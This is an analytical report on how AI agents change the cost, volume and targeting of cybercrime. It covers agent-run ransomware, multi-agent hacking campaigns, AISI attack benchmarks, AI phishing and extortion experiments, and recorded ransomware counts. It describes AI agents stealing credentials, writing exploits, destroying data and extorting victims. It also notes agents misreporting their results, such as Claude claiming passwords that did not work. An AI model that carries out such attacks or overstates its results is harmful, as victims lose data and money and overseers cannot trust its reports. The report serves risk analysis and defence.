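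In July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig named a ransomware attacker JadePuffer. The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026) reported Sysdig's view that an agent had run the whole operation with no person directly steering it. The agent scouted the network, stole credentials, moved through the network and destroyed data. But a person was involved. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* describes a single hacker who automated most of the attack, including the negotiation. In the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), Sysdig's researchers discussed how they had determined that a criminal had directed the agent.

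The attack may also have had no way to make money. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel told Axios that the agent may have made up the bitcoin address in its ransom demand, and that it had not locked the data in a way that allowed recovery. Payments to a made-up address would not reach the attacker, and victims who can't get their files back have little reason to pay. A person who spent ten minutes checking the note would have caught a made-up address, but the agent removed that checking along with the labor of the attack.

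The share of the work done by humans varied among three operators whose servers the security company TrendAI examined. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), one operator in October divided the work among 44 agents, which tested at least 19 organizations and produced a report on each in the same format. A second operator personally led a 24-day campaign and used a language model for planning and building tools. The third, an experienced hacker, used AI only to develop tools and scripts, over at least six campaigns.

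The third operator's gain would be in one-time work, *F*, and might hardly raise the number of targets. Only the first operator had handed much of the per-target work to AI. A news report would call all three "AI-enabled attacks," so an analyst should ask which hours the AI replaced before using a case as evidence. TrendAI concluded that although "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors," AI had enlarged the attackers' workforce.

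### The campaigns side by side

The table combines the published figures with the estimates above. "Target" means one company or website, except in the first row, where the cost per target is for a scan.

| Campaign | Human input | Cost per target | Cost per breach | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online retailers, July–September 2026 | 1,951 prompts; perhaps 3 to 33 minutes per company | $25.46 for a scan | About $50–$115 | Launched attacks, chose among openings, directed the work after entry |
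| 1,200 websites, from 25 September 2026 | Under 100 characters of instructions | About $5 | About $50 | Set tactics; could add hints; had to make money from the access later |
| Payment providers, November 2026 | One prompt per assessment | $3.16 for a scan; $8.85 in all | About $29, or $77 where cards were lost | Chose the industry, screened merchants, packaged cards for sale |
| JadePuffer, July 2026 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Set the agent's direction |
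| Espionage, September 2025 | Perhaps 4–6 decisions per campaign | Not known | Not known | Chose targets, approved each major step, checked results |

The first three campaigns have enough in common that one operator could be behind more than one of them. All three used Cairn and targeted shops or payment companies, and the instructions in the first two were in Chinese. The campaigns are good evidence that a person can attack companies while spending a few minutes on each, but weak evidence about how many criminals do so or whether it works as well against banks or hospitals.

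### Tests on simulated networks

In a test, researchers know how many attempts the agent made and how long a person would have needed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks for such tests. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI tested seven models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%.

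The best single attempt completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total. These steps were shorter than average, and the researchers estimated that they would take an expert about six of the 14 hours that the full attack requires, or 43%. If a person had to do the rest, the work would fall from 14 hours to eight, and the person could complete 1.75 times as many attacks in the same time. Using the share of steps instead would give an estimate of more than three times as many.

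The remaining human work soon shrank. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. Stronger models have come out since. An agent that completes the whole attack three times in ten removes nearly all the human work from those three attempts, and if nobody tries to rescue the other seven, they cost only tokens. For a criminal with many possible targets, this is more useful than an agent that always gets two-thirds of the way.

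The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders and no security software to block the agent, so the success rate against a well-run company would be lower. However, criminals can afford more and longer attempts than the tests allowed. The payment-company scans averaged 266 million tokens, more than two and a half times AISI's largest budget, and cost about $3 each.

AISI's 14 hours and the retail campaign's few minutes per company measure different jobs, so their ratio doesn't show that agents have cut labor a hundredfold. AISI's figure is for taking over a whole corporate network step by step, while many of the retail attacks needed only one weak website. Calculating the reduction would require knowing how long a person would have taken to break into those same shops, and no one has measured that.

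### Tests on people

Researchers can measure both the human time that phishing takes and how often it succeeds. The trial by Heiding and colleagues, which supplied the click rates and costs used earlier to calculate which targets are worth attacking, took place in 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. In that trial, 54% of recipients clicked on emails that an AI tool had researched and written without human help, the same rate as for emails from human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. When a person reviewed and corrected the AI's emails, the rate was 56%, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect in a trial with 101 people.

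Results from one group of people don't transfer to another. In September 2025, Reuters reporters worked with Heiding to send AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. These emails were less personal than those in the 2024 trial, so the lower click rate doesn't show that older people are more careful. It does raise the cost of each success. At five cents per email, and if 2.35% of clicks lead to money, each success costs about $4 in emails when 54% of recipients click and about $19 when 11% do.

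Writing the first message is a small part of a romance scam. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed workers from scam compounds, also tested whether an AI agent could carry on the longer conversation that follows. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with a human and with an AI agent, without knowing which was which. At the end, 46% complied with a harmless request from the agent and 18% with one from the human. Participants also trusted the agent more.

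This is the only one of these tests that covers the stage where scam compounds use most of their labor. But it lasted only a week, while a real scam takes weeks or months, and its 22 participants had no money at stake and were too few to measure the difference precisely. An agent that can hold a conversation for a week might still lose a victim's trust in the second month, or need a supervisor to read the conversations. If one person could supervise 300 conversations instead of conducting 30, the human time per victim would fall from about 17 hours to 1.7.

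### A ransomware prototype for 70 cents

Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, tested how much of an extortion attack a language model could handle after the break-in. Their prototype contains written instructions instead of finished malicious code, and has a model generate each piece of code as it runs. It surveys a machine, picks out the valuable files, chooses what kind of damage to do and writes a ransom note that mentions what it found. The researchers ran it in settings representing a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, using only models that anyone can download.

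Raz and colleagues estimated that each run, which covers the human work on a single machine after entry, costs about $0.70 at commercial prices. They expect that such a low price would let criminals attack victims whose value didn't previously justify an operator's time.

But the prototype starts after the attacker has got in, and it leaves out negotiation, payment, spreading to other machines and hiding from security software, which are among the stages that ransomware crews hire people for. Suppose one infected victim in 100 opens negotiations, and each negotiation takes ten hours at $11 an hour. Negotiation then costs $1.10 per infected victim, more than the software does, so making the software free would lower the total by less than half.

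### From the price of an attempt to the price of a success

A price per target becomes useful only after the analyst knows how often attempts succeed. Let *a* be the cost of one attempt, *s* the share of attempts that get in, *b* the cost of the work after a break-in, and *m* the share of break-ins that bring in money. Then

cost per breach = a / s

cost per paying breach = (a / s + b) / m.

For the 1,200 websites, an attempt costs $5 (*a*) and 10% of attempts succeed (*s*), so a breach costs $50. Nobody knows the cost of human work per breach (*b*) or the share of breaches that lead to money (*m*). If each breach took two hours of someone's time at $11 an hour and one in 20 led to money, a paying breach would cost ($50 + $22) × 20 = $1,440. It would have to bring in at least that much, before costs, for the campaign to be worth running. The $1,440 is 288 times the price of an attempt, and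 most of the difference comes from *b* and *m*, which no report gives.

Under this formula, if the price of an attempt fell from $5 to $1, the cost of a paying breach would fall from $1,440 to $640. A further fall to zero would reduce it only to $440, because the two hours of work after each breach would remain. When those hours are the main expense, an agent that sorts stolen data well helps the attacker more than a cheaper scanner does.

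Some attackers don't pay for the tokens. The second operator in the TrendAI cases aimed to get large amounts of AI computing cheaply by breaking into companies' AI services. Forlini reports that hackers who broke into accounts at OpenCode, an AI coding service, spent the owners' money, as much as $1,700 in some cases. An attacker with a supply of stolen accounts can bring *a* close to zero, though stealing the accounts takes work too.

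### Why published cases look more successful than they are

Security companies usually learn about these campaigns from a server that holds stolen data or a list of victims. An operator who spent $200 on agents and breached nothing leaves less evidence and gives nobody a reason to write about it. Suppose 20 operators each attack 100 companies. Nineteen of them breach one company each, and the twentieth breaches 27. The true success rate is 46 in 2,000, or 2.3%, but a security company that investigates only the twentieth operator will report 27%.

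The choice of which case to publish adds to the problem. A firm that sells protection has a commercial interest in alarming results, and reporters prefer large ones. For example, Satter wrote mostly about the most prolific of the hackers Fagerland observed. The agents may also declare success too easily, as Claude did in the espionage campaign, so their logs can overstate the number of victims unless somebody checks the claims.

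Although the published cases probably overstate how well a typical operator does, they may understate what the best ones achieve. The operators in these cases carelessly left their servers or panels exposed, and Axios reports that researchers see such basic mistakes in many early AI-assisted attacks. More careful criminals may be better at the rest of the work too, and their campaigns are missing from the record. Sela also believes that the retail campaign was larger than Gambit could prove.

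The first problem affects Fagerland's method less, because an open Cairn panel lists failed projects beside successful ones. Its estimate of 10% is a better starting point for *s* than the 26% from the retail campaign, where more than half the projects had vanished. A researcher could improve on it by taking every malicious panel a search finds, including those with no successes, and following each for a fixed number of weeks. Until someone does that, an analyst should try values of *s* from about 2% to 10%. If each attempt costs $5, a breach then costs between $50 and $250.

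## Calculating the change in attack volume and in who is attacked

An analyst first calculates how many targets a crew can attack, then how many are worth attacking, and finally how low in value the attacked targets go. The inputs below are illustrative, and an analyst should replace them with figures for a particular crime.

### How many targets a crew can handle

Ten people who each work 160 hours a month have 1,600 hours between them. If each target takes 20 hours, they can attack 80 a month. If agents cut that to ten minutes, they can attack 9,600, which is 120 times as many.

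Suppose each target costs $25 in model fees, about the price of a scan in the campaign against online retailers. Attacking 9,600 targets a month would then cost $240,000, more than Conti's monthly budget for 81 staff. A crew with $50,000 a month could attack 2,000.

The crew also has to make money from the firms it breaches. In the campaign against 1,200 websites, the agents got into roughly 8%. At that rate, 9,600 attacks would breach 768 firms. If the crew and its launderers can deal with only 50 a month, any attacks beyond 625 a month (50 / 0.08) are wasted. Volume therefore rises from 80 to 625, about eightfold instead of 120-fold.

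A crew's monthly volume is the smallest of four limits:

H / h, B / C, K / s and T.

*H* / *h* and *K* / *s* are the limits on hours and cashing out introduced earlier. *B* is the money the crew can spend on attacks, *C* is the marginal cost per target, and *T* is the number of targets worth attacking. All crews share the same targets.

| Limit | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 80 | 9,600 |
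| Money for tokens | Does not apply | 2,000 |
| Cashing out | 625 | 625 |
| Volume, if enough targets are worth attacking | 80 | 625 |

Once cashing out is the limit, cheaper tokens don't change the attack volume, but a second launderer with the same capacity would double it to 1,250. If the crew could cash out more than 160 breaches a month, its token budget would become the limit. The cash-out limit is less restrictive if some firms pay far more than others.

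### A real crew is slower

Twenty hours per target is an assumption. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made a more careful estimate for a ransomware crew of ten that attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees. They supposed that half of the attempts fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days and a quarter run for ten days. The average is

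0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 person-days,

which they rounded up to five. With six people attacking and four looking after tools and servers, the crew could make six attempts a week. They halved that, because people wait for one another and a group of ten would struggle to manage so many attacks at once. The result is about 150 attempts a year, or 12 or 13 a month. That is less than a sixth of the 80 in the example above, so an analyst who starts from 80 will understate how much agents could change ransomware.

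Murray and colleagues also looked for other limits. Money did not limit the number of attacks, because hardware and software cost the crew only a few thousand dollars a month and the ransomware supplier takes its share only when a victim pays. They saw no shortage of victims either, since there are tens of millions of small firms and many are slow to fix known weaknesses. This supports the claim that labor limited the number of attacks before AI agents, although a firm with a weakness will not necessarily pay.

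They checked the 150 against police and leak data, which suggested three or four successful attacks per person per year. At that rate, a crew of ten would make about 350 attempts a year if one in ten succeeded. They settled on 200, with a plausible range of 75 to 500. The check is weaker than it looks, because their own step-by-step estimate of the success rate was 6.4%, which implies about 550 attempts.

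### Tokens instead of hackers

Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, argues that we should expect the limit on a group's ability to break into networks to become the number of tokens it can use over time, instead of the number of hackers it employs. In the rule, B/C would then replace H/h as the smallest term.

Heelan, a security researcher, tested part of this. Heelan gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and asked them to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, with various defenses switched on. The agents produced more than 40 exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. A run of 30 million tokens with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest task took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and about $50, or closer to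 $150 counting the other agents running in parallel. As the tasks got harder, using more tokens kept producing solutions until Heelan's budget became the limit. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* similarly argues that finding and exploiting flaws is the kind of search that language models do best, so the price of elite attention falls to almost nothing.

Heelan warned that the JavaScript engines in real web browsers are at least ten times as complex as QuickJS. Later results have largely resolved that concern. Vauda's August 2026 essay *Failure got cheap* reports that Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine, while Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, so criminals could not simply buy it.

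Tokens can replace people only if an agent can search for a solution without human help and has a fast, accurate way to check whether it has found one. Writing exploits meets both conditions, because the agent can run the exploit on its own machine and see whether it works. Heelan was less sure about work inside a victim's network, where one wrong move can alert the defenders and end the search. The retail campaign partly supports this doubt. The agents worked inside companies' systems with little supervision, but their cleanup routines destroyed some victims' data, a mistake they could not undo.

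Heelan's conditions also explain why cashing out is harder to hand over to agents. A crew learns whether a firm will pay only after days or weeks of negotiation, and whether it will get the money only when a launderer delivers it or disappears with it. Using more tokens can produce more break-ins, but it doesn't shorten this wait. Heelan's argument is therefore strongest for breaking in and weakest for choosing targets and cashing out.

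Vauda extends the argument about tokens. Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD with about 1,000 runs that cost under $20,000 in total, or about $20 each. At such prices, Vauda argues, the question changes from which targets are worth attacking to how many attempts an attacker can afford. Enough attempts make success nearly certain, even if each one is unlikely to work.

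Vauda adds that more attempts cannot help if one necessary step never succeeds, and gives the example of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored 0 out of 41 on the most serious kind of exploit in a July 2026 test, while leading American models scored 20. But 41 failures can't show that the chance of success is zero. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each one would still fail all 41 about one time in 20, and an attacker with the same chance would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts.

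### How many targets are worth attacking

The profit condition sets the limit *T*, because an attacker works down a ranked list and stops when the next target is no longer profitable. This example assumes a million firms, and each viable one yields $10,000. Using the available clues, the attacker ranks a viable firm above a non-viable one 90% of the time, as in several of Herley's examples. Agents cut the cost of a failed attack from $500 (20 hours at $25 an hour) to $25.

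To calculate the result, suppose that viable and non-viable firms have scores that follow two bell curves with the same spread. For 90% accuracy, their centers must be δ = 1.81 standard deviations apart. The attacker stops at the slope given earlier, ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G). Measured from the center of the non-viable firms, that point is a score of

x = δ/2 + ln(slope) / δ.

The attacker targets a share 1 − Φ(x) of non-viable firms and 1 − Φ(x − δ) of viable ones, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With one firm in 100 viable and a cost of $500, the slope is 4.95 and x is 1.79, so the attacker targets 3.7% of the non-viable firms and 51% of the viable ones.

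| Viable firms | Cost of a failure | Firms attacked | Victims | Attacks that succeed | Attackers' total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $500 | 41,600 | 5,100 | 12% | $20.8 million |
| 1 in 100 | $25 | 451,000 | 9,500 | 2.1% | $11.3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 | 1,200 | 105 | 8.8% | $0.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $25 | 80,000 | 656 | 0.8% | $2.0 million |

"Victims" here means firms that attackers make money from, so the success rate is lower than the share of firms breached. When one firm in 100 is viable, the 20-fold cut in cost produces 11 times as many attacks but less than twice as many victims. When one in 1,000 is viable, it produces 67 times as many attacks and six times as many victims.

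Attacks grow faster than victims because attackers were already targeting the firms most likely to be viable. When a failed attack costs $500, a firm is worth attacking only if its chance of being viable is at least one in 21. At $25, one in 401 is enough. In the population with one viable firm in 100, the extra 409,500 attacks produce only about 4,400 more victims, or one per 92 attacks, compared with one per eight for the original attacks. The number of victims could at most double, because the population contains 10,000 viable firms and attackers were already reaching half of them.

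The table supports the argument in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attackers can accept a low success rate. It also means that a firm's security staff may see many more attempts while its insurer sees a modest rise in claims.

Vauda's suggestion that choosing targets will stop mattering holds only in the population with more viable targets. If each failed attack costs $25 and one firm in 100 is viable, attacking all million firms would earn about $75 million, compared with $84 million for careful selection. If one in 1,000 is viable, attacking every firm would lose $15 million, while careful selection would earn $4.6 million.

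### Putting capacity and volume together

The table shows how many attacks are worth making, but attackers may not have the capacity to make them all. At 20 hours each, the 41,600 attacks worth making at the old cost would keep 520 crews of ten busy for a month. At ten minutes each, 47 such crews could make all 451,000 in a month.

Suppose 50 crews are active. Without agents, they attack 50 × 80 = 4,000 firms a month, a tenth of the worthwhile ones. With agents and no other limits, they have time to attack 480,000, but only 451,000 are worthwhile, so monthly attacks rise 113-fold. If each crew can cash out only 50 breaches, it stops after attacking 625 firms. The total is then 50 × 625 = 31,250, and attacks rise about eightfold. The inputs about AI are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much the crews can cash out.

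New crews can also raise the total. If agents let 100 crews operate instead of 50, the cash-out limit allows 62,500 attacks, provided the new crews can find their own launderers. If they have to share the existing ones, attack volume doesn't change.

### How far down the scale attackers go

In practice a few firms are worth a lot to an attacker and most are worth very little, but the calculation so far assumes the attacker gains the same amount from every viable firm. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* models these differences with *power laws*, which fit things like wealth and fame. In a power law with exponent α, the number of targets worth more than *v* is proportional to v^(−α). If α is above 1, the total value of those targets is proportional to v^(1 − α).

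Suppose α is 1.1 and 10,000 firms are each worth more than $500 to an attacker, after allowing for the chance of failure. If agents cut the cost of an attack from $500 to $25, the number of firms worth attacking rises by a factor of 20^1.1, or about 27, to 270,000. The total value of those firms to attackers rises by only 35% (a factor of 20^0.1), from $55 million to $74 million. The original 10,000 firms are worth an average of $5,500 each, and the 260,000 new ones about $74.

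Criminals' income could rise by a third while the number of firms that have to worry about them rises 27-fold, which is the clearest reason to measure *targeting breadth* separately from money. The result depends heavily on the exponent.

| Exponent | Targets worth attacking, after a 20-fold cost cut | Value within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 21 times as many | 1.06 times as much |
| 1.1 | 27 times as many | 1.35 times as much |
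| 1.5 | 89 times as many | 4.5 times as much |
| 2 | 400 times as many | 20 times as much |

The more evenly value is spread among potential victims, the more cheap attacks add to criminals' income. If American wealth followed a power law all the way down, Herley's figure that fewer than 2% of people have above-average wealth would imply an exponent of about 1.02 or lower. Real wealth follows a power law only near the top, and the amounts firms would pay an extortionist may be spread more evenly than their wealth. An analyst could estimate the exponent from a list of past ransoms, though such a list leaves out the small firms nobody attacked.

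The calculation also assumes that attackers can see what each firm is worth and that small firms are as easy to breach as large ones. Small firms tend to have weaker defenses, so the real shift toward them could be larger.

A firm that is worth little to a criminal can still lose a lot. In their ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues put the average ransom at $165,000 per successful attack, counting the 70% of victims who pay nothing, and the average recovery cost at $650,000. If the ratio were similar for smaller firms, they would lose about five times what attackers collected, including the ransom. The ratio is probably higher for the smallest firms, because they have to pay to rebuild their networks even if they can afford little or no ransom.

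### Software with few users

The same reasoning applies to the choice of software to attack. In Carlini and colleagues' formula, an attacker breaks even at

victims needed = one-time cost / profit per victim.

If a weakness costs $1,000 to find and an attacker earns 25 cents from each victim, a program needs 4,000 users before it is worth studying. If the one-time cost falls 20-fold, the program needs only 200. If the popularity of programs followed a power law with an exponent of 1.1, 27 times as many programs would become worth studying, but attackers would reach only 35% more users.

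To see whether models could find such weaknesses, Carlini and colleagues downloaded 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. They spent $270 having Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for flaws in the code. The model reported flaws in 54 extensions. The researchers checked each report by hand and found that 19 were real, three of them serious. They wrote to the developers, but only one replied and fixed the flaw.

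Each serious flaw cost $90 in model fees, so at 25 cents per victim an extension would need 360 users to cover that cost. People also checked the 54 reports. If each check took half an hour at $25 an hour, the cost per serious flaw rises to $315 and the number of users needed to 1,260, more than any of the extensions had. If the agent checked its own reports for $5 each, the number of users needed would fall to 720. Here, too, the price of the model matters less than whether a person has to check its output.

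Carlini and colleagues concluded in May 2025 that this attack was not yet profitable. They pointed out that companies with millions of users paid researchers an average of only $501 for reporting broadly similar flaws. They expected the attack to become profitable once equally capable models were much cheaper.

### Tailored extortion

Agents might also raise the profit per victim by finding something on each computer that its owner would pay to keep secret. To test this, Carlini and colleagues sorted the Enron emails by employee and, for each of the 150 employees, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe everyone that person wrote to. The answers correctly showed that one employee was having an affair with a colleague. Only that model did this reliably, and processing the whole collection cost several thousand dollars. If the total was $3,000, that is $20 per person and $3,000 for the one secret,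 not counting the cost of the extortion itself. A hundredfold fall in price would cut the cost of the secret to $30. The researchers had already seen a fall of that size between the original GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, which was also better at finding passwords.

Such a fall would also spread attacks to more languages. When the researchers translated emails containing passwords into other languages, a standard scanning tool found 21 of the passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, less than a tenth as many as in English. The AI model's results varied by no more than 6% between languages. Some people may have been safer because criminals' tools handled their languages badly, and agents remove that protection.

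In another experiment, researchers gave a model control of a web page where a user had logged in to a bank, and told it to send $500 to a given address. The model navigated the site's menus and filled in the transfer form, using about a million tokens, which cost $3. The attack would have failed at the real bank, which asks customers for a second confirmation before paying anyone new. Cheaper tokens could save the attacker at most $3 per attempt, so they would change the expected profit far less than the confirmation step does.

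Carlini and colleagues say that a model's mistakes do an attacker little harm, since a 10% failure rate reduces the value of an attack by only 10%. This is right when a failure wastes only tokens, but it understates the harm when a failure takes up a person's time or, as in a long fraud, makes the criminal lose a bank account.

### What experts estimated

Murray and colleagues took a different route to the same question and asked experts for each number. Their model multiplies four factors:

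annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

For ransomware against small firms, the baseline without AI was 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. For this scenario only, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how the factors would change with AI tools of different abilities, as measured by two standard tests of hacking skill. For all nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage, the researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer in the roles of five different experts.

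In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts raised their estimate of attempts per crew from 200 a year to about 215 with the AI of late 2025, and to about 250 with AI that could solve the hardest test problems. They raised their estimate of the number of crews from ten to about 12 and then 18. Multiplying these most likely values gives 1.3 times as many attacks with the AI of late 2025 and 2.2 times as many with the stronger AI. These multiples are rough because the estimates have long tails. For example, the estimates of attempts per crew with the stronger AI ranged from 72 to 712 a year.

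These increases are tiny compared with the 120-fold gain in capacity from cutting 20 hours to ten minutes. The simulated experts were cautious because more attacks bring more risk of detection, crews need more servers, and someone still has to check the AI's work. The human experts disagreed. Some pointed out that the technical steps take the most time and that AI can shorten them drastically, while others doubted that crews would want to attract the police by making many more attacks. On the number of crews, some thought the hardest part of joining a ransomware group was being accepted, since LockBit asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin.

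The simulated experts were probably too cautious. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% below those of the human experts. If 250 attempts were 70% too low, the figure would be about 830, still only four times the baseline. They also relied on old tests. The strongest AI in the exercise could solve 55% of the problems in one test and 12.5% in the other, and by late 2026 the column for AI that solves everything is probably the better guide. In the campaign against 1,200 websites, agents made six times as many attempts in three weeks as the baseline crew of ten makes in a year. Breaking into a poorly kept website is much easier than completing a ransomware attack, so this comparison can't be used to estimate the increase for ransomware, but it shows that attempts can grow far more than 25%.

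### Where volume falls

Murray and colleagues define *volume uplift* as the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it, so a value below one means fewer attacks. Volume rose in most scenarios, with the largest increases for phishing by amateurs and data theft by groups of one to three people. Volume fell for espionage by the most capable states with the AI of late 2025.

A fall is plausible because the simulated experts thought that current tools could mislead skilled hackers or slow them down. Anthropic found a mild version of this in the espionage campaign it described in 2025, when Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work. But part of the fall comes from the method, as the researchers note. The baseline estimates had a long tail of high values. When the simulated experts estimated the same quantities for attackers using AI, they often gave a narrower and more even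 range, which lowers the average even if the most likely value hasn't changed. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI reduces espionage, and it doesn't justify entering a number below one.

The researchers also looked at *target uplift*, the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims, whereas targeting breadth concerns smaller ones. They found little sign of target uplift in ransomware. More crews went after small firms, and successful attacks on those firms rose sharply, but attacks on firms with revenue above $250 million rose only a little. The evidence was mixed for attacks on electricity networks and similar infrastructure. More attackers went after large facilities, but successes rose faster at small ones.

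The ransomware result shows a shift in the same direction as the power-law calculation. It can't confirm the size of the shift, because the study's "small" firms had revenue of $10 million to $50 million and at least 75 employees. The 260,000 newly worthwhile targets in the power-law example are more like corner shops and dental practices, which the study didn't model. It also left out any response from defenders.

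### The inputs that matter most

An analyst should vary one input at a time to see which one changes the answer. The table starts from the million firms, of which one in 1,000 is viable, with a gain of $10,000, a cost of $25 and 90% accuracy.

| Change | Firms attacked | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 | 656 |
| 1 in 100 viable | 451,000 | 9,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 viable | 3,700 | 19 |
| Cost of a failure $50 | 37,000 | 507 |
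| Gain $20,000 | 152,000 | 783 |
| Accuracy 80% | 87,000 | 431 |
| Accuracy 95% | 61,000 | 779 |

Density matters far more than anything else. A tenfold fall in density cuts the number of victims by 97%, while doubling the cost of a failure halves the number of attacks but cuts the number of victims by less than a quarter. Better judgment lets the attacker make fewer attacks and find more victims, so if agents also improve criminals' judgment, attack counts may understate the harm.

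Density is also the input with the least evidence behind it. One way to estimate it is to multiply the share of attacks that breach a firm, 8%, by the share of breaches that bring in money, assumed to be one in 20. This gives a density of one in 250. The cut from $500 to $25 then raises the number of firms attacked from about 12,000 to 262,000, or 22-fold, and the number of victims from about 1,260 to 3,510, or nearly threefold. The true density across all firms is probably lower, because the 8% comes from websites the attackers had already picked as promising.

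A security company that recovers a criminal's server could track the 50 or 100 firms the criminal breached and see which ones lose money over six months. That could improve the estimate of density more than measuring the price of another scan.

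## Checking the estimate against recorded attacks

The worked examples predicted that once agents do the work, there would be 8 to 113 times as many attacks and two to six times as many victims, depending on the inputs, and that attacks would spread to small firms that attackers had previously ignored. Records up to late 2026 show much smaller changes, partly because no public record counts attempts. Most count only the victims of certain crimes.

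### Names on the ransomware gangs' websites

Ransomware gangs publish the names of firms they have attacked on websites to pressure them into paying, and security companies count the names. NordStellar, part of Nord Security, monitors more than 200 of these sites, according to its *Ransomware statistics 2025 Q2*.

Three companies' counts of ransomware victims for the third quarter of 2026 are all high. Check Point counted 2,830, its highest quarterly total (Davison 2026, *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*). Comparitech, a research firm, counted 2,627, 61% more than a year earlier (Coker 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). Nord counted 2,894, a 50% rise (Palmer 2026, *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy*). The companies read many of the same websites, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

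Recorded ransomware attacks were growing almost as fast before the agent-run campaigns of 2026. GuidePoint Security's *Q3 2025 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2025) reports a 50% rise in victims between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, from 1,048 to 1,576. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *2025 Saw 45% Increase in Ransomware Attacks* reports that Nord's total for 2025 was 45% above its 2024 total. If ransomware would have kept growing by 45% a year without agents, agents could have added about 11% based on Comparitech's 61% growth figure (1.61 / 1.45 = 1.11), or about 3% based on Nord's 50%. Both are less than the 30% increase that Murray and colleagues' simulated experts expected from the AI of late 2025.

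Nord's quarterly figures are flatter still. Its published totals for 2025 imply about 2,900 victims in the last quarter of that year. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Ransomware Attacks up 20% Year-Over-Year* gives 2,676 for the first quarter of 2026 and 2,581 for the second, so the third-quarter count of 2,894 was about the same as the count nine months earlier. Nord revises these figures as it finds old cases, and the 8.6% quarterly rise that Palmer reports implies that it has since raised the second-quarter count to about 2,665.

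The lists also leave out the agent campaigns that researchers have documented best, in which operators attacked online shops and payment companies to steal card numbers. Card thieves have no reason to publish their victims' names, so the ransomware lists could stay the same while agents were transforming card theft.

### More names without more attacks

Gangs write these lists themselves and have reasons to exaggerate. Only 247 of Comparitech's 2,627 victims had confirmed an attack. CYFIRMA's *Tracking Ransomware* (2026) warns that its counts may include duplicates, disputed claims and old victims that gangs have reposted.

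The lists can also grow when a smaller share of victims pays, because gangs mainly name firms that refuse. Suppose gangs breach 1,000 firms and 30% pay quickly enough to stay off the list, leaving 700 names. If only 20% pay, the same 1,000 breaches produce 800 names, a 14% rise. The share of victims who pay fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

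One break-in can also add many names to a gang's list of victims. Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2025) describes how the gang Qilin broke into a South Korean IT provider in 2025 and listed 28 companies it reached that way. Another gang, The Gentlemen, attacked the South African technology company MIP Holdings, which paid a ransom. The gang later started listing MIP's clients to get ransoms from them as well.

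Better reporting raises the public count of attacks, just as more crime does. *Q3 ransomware attacks up 36 percent year-on-year* (BetaNews) cites an estimate by BlackFog, a security company, that nearly 85% of ransomware attacks in the third quarter of 2025 went unreported. If the share made public rose from 15% to 20%, the public count would rise by a third with no change in the number of attacks. *BlackFog Q3 2026 Ransomware Report* (Robb, 2026) announces the highest third-quarter total of publicly disclosed attacks on record, so an analyst should check whether the total including unreported attacks rose as well.

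Nord explains the 2026 rise without mentioning AI. Its researchers think police action against LockBit, BlackCat and RansomHub held the numbers down in 2025 and that the gangs have since recovered. They also say many gangs now steal files and threaten to publish them without locking the victim's computers, which is faster and lets one group hit many victims at once. If they are right, this supports the idea that labor limits attacks, since attacks rose when the work per victim fell. But the work fell because gangs skipped a step, and agents may have had nothing to do with it.

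### Which gangs grew

The labor explanation predicts that a crew with agents will attack more firms than it used to. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) puts the ten largest groups' share of recorded attacks at 71% in the first quarter, and Davison puts it at 49% in the third. Multiplying each share by that quarter's total separates the growth in attacks by the ten largest groups from the growth in attacks by all others.

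| Victims listed | First quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest groups | about 1,510 | about 1,390 |
| All other groups | about 610 | about 1,440 |
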